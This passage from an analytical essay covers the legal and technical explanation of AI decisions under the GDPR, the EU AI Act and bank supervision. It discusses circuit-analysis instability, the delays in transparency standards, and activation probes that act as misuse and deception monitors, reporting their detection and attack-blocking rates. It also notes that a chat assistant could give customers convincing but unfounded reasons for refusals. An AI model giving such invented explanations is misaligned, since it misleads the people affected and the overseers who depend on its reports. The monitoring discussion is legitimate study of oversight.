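*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) also varied the analyst's choices, and got a much less reassuring result. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an old language model, completes sentences like "John and Mary were in the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He combined published settings in 15,840 ways and turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under the AI Act. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to the model's early layers,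 and the next most common to its late layers. The circuits also behaved differently when he tested them, so the statements were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

The evaluation metric was the most influential setting, but requiring everyone to use the same one reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Mahale tested one small model on one task and weighted every combination equally, whereas real analysts might mostly use a few popular ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to solve the instability directly, by finding circuits that are guaranteed not to change when the examples do.

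The most practical reply, which Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss, is that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts and helps to control what the model does. That is enough for many purposes. If two accounts of the filter both correctly predict that "upsetting" would pass, the customer can rely on either. But if they agree on every message the supplier tested and disagree about hers, she can't tell from those tests which one to rely on.

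### Filters that read activations

A probe can also work as a filter. An ordinary learned filter reads text, and an accurate one may be a second language model that must process the whole conversation again. A probe reuses activations the main model has already computed, so it adds little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, cites studies in which probes detected risky conversations or deception, often earlier and with less computation than text classifiers.

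*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the AI company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 weights and reads the activations of Beam, the company's language model, at every token. It carries information forward from earlier tokens, so its score reflects the whole conversation. It was trained on over a million passages labelled by a language model.

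The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a deliberately challenging validation set. In the test, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the probe on one additional chip slowed Beam's output for 64 simultaneous users by 0.6%.

In a replay of attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The second figure counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply, so a company would have to hold each reply back until it was complete to get the full reduction. The 5% false-positive rate could also be a serious problem. If it were the same for ordinary customers, 50 of every 1,000 harmless conversations would trigger a flag, though ordinary conversations are probably easier to classify than those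 in the validation set.

A filter like this is not purely an input-output control, because it inspects the model between the input and the output. A lender can put a text filter in front of almost any chat assistant, but it can add a probe only if it can read the assistant's activations. If the supplier updates the assistant, the lender has to test the probe again and probably retrain it. To reproduce a block, an auditor needs the same version of the model as well as the logged text.

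A filter that reads activations still produces a score from a learned model, with no explanation of that score. The lender could see at which token the score crossed the threshold, which is useful, but earlier tokens may have contributed.

### What a regulator could ask for

These methods require running the model and reading its activations. For a closed model, usually only the developer can do this, unless it gives an auditor special access. Anyone with enough computing power can study a model whose weights are public, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for several such models. A lender that rents a filter and receives only verdicts can't use these methods.

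The costs vary enormously:

| Method | Cost for one output | Cost beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | very little, once the model is running | labelled examples for each concept |
| Attribution graph | one to two hours for a trained person, plus checks | training the replacement model |
| Description in words | about 500 tokens of text for each token explained | training two copies of the model |

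The blocked message "This refusal is killing me. What did I do wrong?" is about 13 tokens long, so describing all of it at one layer would take around 6,500 tokens. That is practical for handling a complaint, but not for every message. Training takes more computation. For a medium-sized open model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

No provision of the GDPR, Regulation B or the AI Act discussed above specifically requires an explanation based on activations. The closest is Annex IV of the AI Act, which lists the required contents of a high-risk system's technical documentation. As Mahale quotes it, a provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system" and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. A provider could use an attribution graph for this, but simpler tests could also work. The graph would be a poor explanation for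 a customer, since the Court of Justice has held that a detailed description of every step isn't concise or intelligible enough.

A regulator could reasonably ask suppliers to disclose whether a filter reads activations, which model version it needs, and how often it blocks harmless messages. The regulator shouldn't accept a circuit diagram as proof of why a system produced an output. If a supplier says its filter blocked a message because of a "threat" feature, the supplier should have to specify a method for suppressing that feature and predict how doing so will affect the filter's score. An inspector with access to the system could then test the prediction on that message and on others the supplier hasn't seen.

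For the lender's scoring model, changing five months at an address to two years and reading the new score takes much less work than looking inside the model, and it answers the customer's question. Looking inside makes more sense when changing the input leaves several possible explanations, as with "killing", or when a developer is trying to fix the fault.

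## Why regulators leave the words undefined

A regulator could tell a lender exactly what it wants, such as a log with certain entries, an error rate for each filter, or a counterfactual that an inspector can check by running the scoring model. The AI Act instead asks for systems that are "sufficiently transparent", and most bank supervisors ask for models that directors and staff understand. There are at least six possible reasons for this:

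1. A law should outlast today's techniques.
2. Different people need different explanations.
3. Lawmakers could agree on a word but not on its meaning.
4. Lawmakers left the detail to standards bodies.
5. Nobody has an accepted test of a good explanation.
6. Companies would do only the minimum that a precise rule required.

Some of these have much better evidence behind them than others, and several would justify a broad definition but not the lack of one.

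### When vagueness is cheaper

Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar, compared the costs of precise and vague laws in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. If the law says only "drive at a reasonable speed", a court settles most of the content afterwards. Lawyers call this second kind of law a "standard", but "open provision" is a less confusing name here because a European harmonised standard is supposed to work more like a rule.

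A rule costs more to write than an open provision, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. But an open provision costs more to use, because every company has to pay for advice on what a court would decide, and the court then has to decide it. The choice depends mainly on how often the same situation comes up. Working out the answer once is cheaper if the situation comes up thousands of times in much the same form, but much of that work would be wasted if cases are rare or all different.

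Suppose a precise rule on explanations costs 2 million euros to draft and each company spends 5,000 euros applying it, while an open provision costs 200,000 euros to draft but each company spends 30,000 euros on lawyers. The precise rule saves each company 25,000 euros, so it is cheaper overall once more than 72 companies have to follow it. If new techniques forced lawmakers to rewrite the rule twice, drafting would cost 6 million euros in total and each company would spend 15,000 euros. The rule would then be cheaper only if about 387 or more companies had to follow it, assuming that the legal advice on the open provision remained valid.

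A legislature may prefer a provision that leaves its terms undefined, even when it costs more in total, because the legislature pays for the drafting while companies pay the lawyers.

On Kaplow's analysis, credit suits a rule because lenders refuse huge numbers of people on broadly similar grounds. The AI Act is much better suited to open provisions, since its high-risk uses range from hiring and education to border control and the courts. A legislature could still combine the two, with an open provision for all the listed uses and precise rules for the common cases.

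### Changing techniques and different audiences

Laws that name techniques age badly. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system by a list of technologies. In *Get Your Act Together*, Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) called this approach brittle because somebody would have to keep updating the list. The final Act dropped it. If the law had required lenders to use LIME, a leading explanation method in 2016, they would still have to use the method that Sovrano and colleagues ranked last for explanations to affected people.

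But this is only a reason not to name a method. A definition that states the purpose of an explanation can remain valid as techniques change, just as an undefined word can. US credit law, for example, requires a lender to give its actual reasons for denying credit, whatever technique produced the score, and that duty has stayed in force as lenders moved from paper scorecards to machine learning.

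The argument that audiences differ has the same weakness. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues agree that directors, consumers and regulators may need different explanations, and they cite a Canadian report that adds three other factors: what needs explaining, how much the use matters, and how complex the model is. Yet they find that most existing requirements don't distinguish between audiences. If differing needs were the main reason for vagueness, one would expect the requirements to set a separate duty for each audience, or at least to state whom the explanation is for.

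Kaplow separates precision from simplicity. A rule can be long and have different provisions for different people, so having several audiences makes a rule harder to write but not impossible.

### A definition that lawmakers removed

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the AI Act, which defined transparency in two places. A new Article 4a, on principles for all AI systems, contained nearly the same sentence as recital 27 of the final Act, including the phrase "appropriate traceability and explainability". Parliament also added a definition to Article 13, on high-risk systems, under which transparency meant using all technical means available within the state of the art to make a system's output interpretable to its provider and user. Users also had to know in general how the system worked, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected.

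After negotiations with the Council, which represents national governments, the first definition became a recital and the second disappeared. Under the final Article 13, a provider can argue that a score is interpretable if the lender's staff know what level of risk it indicates. That would have been much harder to argue under Parliament's text, where the lender was expected to be able to explain the refusal to the customer.

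The phrase "sufficiently transparent" was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, without a definition, so the vagueness didn't begin as a compromise. Lawmakers may still have agreed on the word without agreeing on its meaning. But Article 4a also covered other principles, such as privacy and human oversight, and the negotiators removed all of them from the binding text together, so they may have objected to binding principles in general. They met in private, and the published text is consistent with either explanation.

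When legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, they clarified the definition of "safety component" but still left "transparency" undefined. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) calls the clarification helpful.

### Leaving the detail to standards bodies

The best-supported reason is that European lawmakers intended technical standards to fill in the detail. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explains that product laws have usually worked this way since 1985, with legislation setting "essential requirements" and harmonised standards supplying the technical details. The Commission requested standards on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published in the Official Journal. Its *General FAQ* lists transparency among the subjects requested, along with logging and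 human oversight.

The request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43. Article 13 is among them, so the standard should help determine what a provider must tell the lender. The request doesn't cover Article 86, which gives the refused customer a right to an explanation. Lawmakers have left the meaning of that article to national authorities and courts.

The two bodies that write the standards, CEN and CENELEC, have reorganised this one several times:

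- In November 2024 national experts received a single draft framework, according to StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024).
- By August 2025 the first part of CEN-CENELEC's framework covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. A second part, as listed by the Serbian standards institute ISS (2025), covered accuracy and robustness.
- In March 2026 CEN-CENELEC had a new third part, on transparency and human oversight.
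- In May 2026 CEN-CENELEC sent the first part out for comment, and it now covered only logging.
- By July 2026 transparency had become the second part and human oversight the third, in the list given by Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

The draft on human oversight followed in August, with public comments in Germany until 7 October. The transparency draft is the last of the three, and its CEN-CENELEC entry in the German catalogue lists it for January 2027. The entry's summary is about transparency, but it still has the old title "Accuracy and robustness", so a provider who searched the catalogue by title would miss it.

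None of these entries explains the split. One plausible reason is that the drafters could settle what a log should record sooner than what makes a system transparent. They also had an international standard on logging to build on. But international standards bodies have also published documents on transparency and explainability, so a lack of material can't be the whole explanation.

The result will not be tailored to credit either. CEN-CENELEC's entry summarises the transparency part as "not specific to any particular sector", so the same text will have to suit both a lender's scoring model and software that assesses asylum claims. Gyevnar and colleagues preferred the British plan, under which each sector's regulator would define what transparency requires, partly because those regulators know their field. On Kaplow's analysis, the plan has another advantage, because a credit regulator sees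 enough similar cases to make a precise rule worth writing.

### Who writes the definition

Delegation moves the decision to people whom voters can't easily identify. The Commission describes standard-setting as a private activity, driven by the market and based on consensus. Seven of its officials follow the AI committee as observers and advisers, but they don't draft the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality requirements apply to all ongoing projects.

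Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. It had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it held no documents that showed them. This lack of records is itself a fair ground for complaint, because it makes the claim of dominance hard to confirm or refute. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). That process will also define the transparency that the Commission asked of companies.

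Draft standards go out for comment, and the Commission assesses each finished standard before citing it in the Official Journal. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act. The European Parliament and national governments can object after a standard has been cited, and the Commission can then withdraw the citation. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the Act's essential requirements and followed the proper procedure. Many different standards could meet the essential requirement to be "sufficiently transparent".

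Gyevnar and colleagues predicted in 2023 that industry influence would lead standards bodies to favour transparency that helps companies show compliance over transparency that helps users. The draft on transparency will be the first real test of that prediction.

### The postponement

Leaving the detail to standards bodies works only if they finish in time. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers should manage quality, and were still developing the others.

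In response, legislators postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to August 2028. One reason, stated in the amending law, was that the standards were late. Another was that some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

Banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks those requirements are too demanding, and she calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postponed the requirements.

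She is clearly right about the wording of the transparency duty, since Article 13 is as vague as before. The extra time may also not be enough. The logging part went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for a year later. If the transparency part goes out for comment in January 2027 and takes as long, it will appear in early 2028, after the lender's provider has to comply with Article 13. The Commission would still have to assess and cite it. The provider might therefore have to design its system around a draft.

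The postponement also shows that the vagueness was a problem for companies. If "sufficiently transparent" had been clear enough to follow without a standard, the late standard would have been a much weaker reason to postpone that duty.

### Missing tests and minimal compliance

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that one of the main limits of current methods is that there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also cite Singapore's financial regulator, which found no established way to explain the outputs of generative AI. The research on SHAP, written reasoning and circuits is consistent with this. Lawmakers who wanted to require "a faithful explanation" of every output would therefore have no general test to put in the law.

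This is a good reason not to promise too much, but narrower claims can be tested. An inspector can check a claim that two years at an address would have raised a score to 611. A lawmaker could require that kind of statement and wait to legislate on "explainability" until somebody finds a better test.

The fear of minimal compliance has some support, since US lenders were tempted to tick the nearest reason on Regulation B's sample forms. But companies also do the minimum when a rule leaves its terms undefined. Dun & Bradstreet and the Berlin bank both had to give their customers "meaningful information" under the GDPR, and the vague wording let them argue that a useless answer was enough.

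Regulators can better guard against box-ticking by requiring a result, as the EU does for safeguards against sexual images made without consent. Under that rule, a provider whose filter fails gains nothing by describing it well. For explanations, the nearest equivalent would be to require reasons that a customer can use to correct a mistake or contest a refusal.

### Bank supervisors

Bank supervisors were vague for a different reason. Most of the guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed never mentions explainability, although the duties it sets out imply it. The older of the two US documents on their list dates from 2011, when banks relied mostly on models that their staff could follow. A bank that documented such a model and had it independently checked would usually understand it too, so the supervisors had little need to define explainability and may have left the word out for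 that reason. The newer document, the OCC's 2021 handbook, updates that guidance for AI and does define explainability.

The concern is older than current AI. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international rules for banks, warned that a "black box" that bank staff didn't understand well gave no confidence in a bank's credit ratings.

Updating a guideline can take years. Canada's supervisor issued guideline E-23 in 2017 and published a new draft in November 2023. In the draft, it expected banks to check that the relevant people could understand a model. The final version came out in September 2025 and takes effect in May 2027, three and a half years after the draft. A guideline that named particular explanation tools in 2023 could easily be out of date by then.

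Existing guidance also puts the most pressure on banks to understand the models that are hardest to understand. Supervisors tell banks to check risky models more thoroughly, and a model that nobody can explain counts as riskier. Taken literally, the guidance could stop banks from using such models at all.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a way out. A supervisor could let a bank use a model that falls short of the usual explainability requirements, on these conditions:

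- The model performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones.
- The gap in explainability is limited, and the use isn't too risky.
- The bank tests often whether the model's outputs stay stable, and outsiders may test this too.
- Staff monitor the outputs, and automatic "circuit breakers" stop the model in extreme situations.
- If a serious fault could harm customers or the bank, the bank is ready to stop using the model quickly.

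For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest tighter limits, such as allowing complex models only for certain kinds of loan.

This is a sensible proposal because it calls for things a bank can measure. It also uses input-output controls in a new way, with a circuit breaker partly making up for a model that nobody can explain. That works best if the control is a written rule, such as "stop if refusals double in a day". If the control is another learned model, the supervisor has to ask for an explanation of that one too.

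But the proposal depends on the missing definition, because a supervisor can't tell whether the gap in a model's explainability is "limited" without deciding how much explainability is enough. The condition on performance may also not be met. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the view that complex models are not always more accurate, which agrees with Rudin's argument for readable models.

Vagueness does less harm in bank supervision than in consumer law, because supervisors deal with the same banks year after year. An examiner who gets a poor explanation of a bank's model can ask for a better one before anyone loses money, but a customer who is refused credit gets only one letter. A waiver from a bank supervisor also wouldn't release the lender from its duties to that customer under the GDPR or, in the United States, Regulation B.

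### What vagueness costs, and what can be said for it

Edwards and Veale warned that a right to explanation could become an illusion. Gyevnar and colleagues apply this warning to the AI Act, under which a company may keep making poor automated decisions as long as the people affected get "some" explanation. Language models make such explanations much easier to produce. The lender's chat assistant can write a convincing reason for every refusal in seconds without access to the scoring model, and an official who checks only that each letter contains a clear explanation would pass them all.

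A provider that decides for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means bears the risk of having misread the law. A large company can employ lawyers and send an expert to the standards committee, which a small company may not be able to afford. The July 2026 amendment gives smaller companies simpler technical documentation and lower penalties, but as White & Case note, it leaves many of the substantive requirements in place. A small provider of scoring models must still work out what the undefined term requires.

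Consultants offer to interpret the terms that regulators leave undefined. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association, explains Article 13, recommends the unfinished European standard as a guide, and ends by offering consulting projects and workshops. This is legitimate, and a small company may well need the help, but the page shows how shaky such advice can be at this stage. It defines transparency as the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used", a definition taken from an international report on software testing. A provider could meet that definition by giving the lender 4.2 million weights, without helping the lender interpret a score. Reading the draft standards also costs money, with the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft on human oversight priced from 105.20 euros.

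The best defence of vagueness is that lawmakers who define a term too early may define it badly. If the GDPR had required companies to disclose their formulas, as the expert in CK's case recommended, people would have received formulas they couldn't use. Because the law said only "meaningful information", the Court of Justice could ask for something CK could understand. The ruling now applies to scoring methods that nobody had thought of when the GDPR was drafted, and companies no longer have to guess about that point.

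That answer came in 2025, almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply, and only because CK kept suing over a cheap phone contract, which few people would do. Courts clarify an open provision only when somebody brings a case, and people who get a plausible but false explanation have no reason to bring one. Courts are therefore more likely to correct obviously useless explanations than convincing but false ones.

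### Legal transparency and technical explainability

Gyevnar and colleagues offer a deeper reason for the mismatch between the law and the technology. Researchers in explainable AI usually treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, which can be assessed by examining the system alone. Lawyers treat it as a feature of the relationship between a system and the people who build, use and are affected by it. They want it as a means to other ends, such as finding out who is to blame for a mistake or letting a customer contest a decision. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that nobody should equate the two, and that engineers should ask which designs help or hinder the law's aims.

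If the lender replaced its model with a short table of points, researchers would call the new model transparent. But the customer would be no better off if the lender kept the table secret, gave no reasons and ignored complaints. A lender with an unreadable model could give her most of what the law is meant to provide by publishing its error rates, sending accurate counterfactuals and correcting wrong data promptly.

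Copying a technical definition into law could also make the law too broad. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an explainable system as one whose output comes with a second, automatically generated output that has "the syntactic form of an explanation". They add that an explanation should be relevant and accurate, but under a law that copied only the first part, the chat assistant's guess about the customer's address would count as an explanation.

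So the law shouldn't simply adopt the engineers' meaning, but it can still have its own. Gyevnar and colleagues expect some ambiguity in a law as broad as the AI Act and accept that courts will settle much of it. They still ask legislators to define transparency, interpretability and explainability better, because judges who lack a shared vocabulary with technical experts will struggle to assess what those experts tell them. For instance, they point out that the proposal didn't define a system's "output". For a lender, that could be the score of 571, the refusal, or the numbers the model computed on the way, and a provider could explain one of them well without explaining the others.
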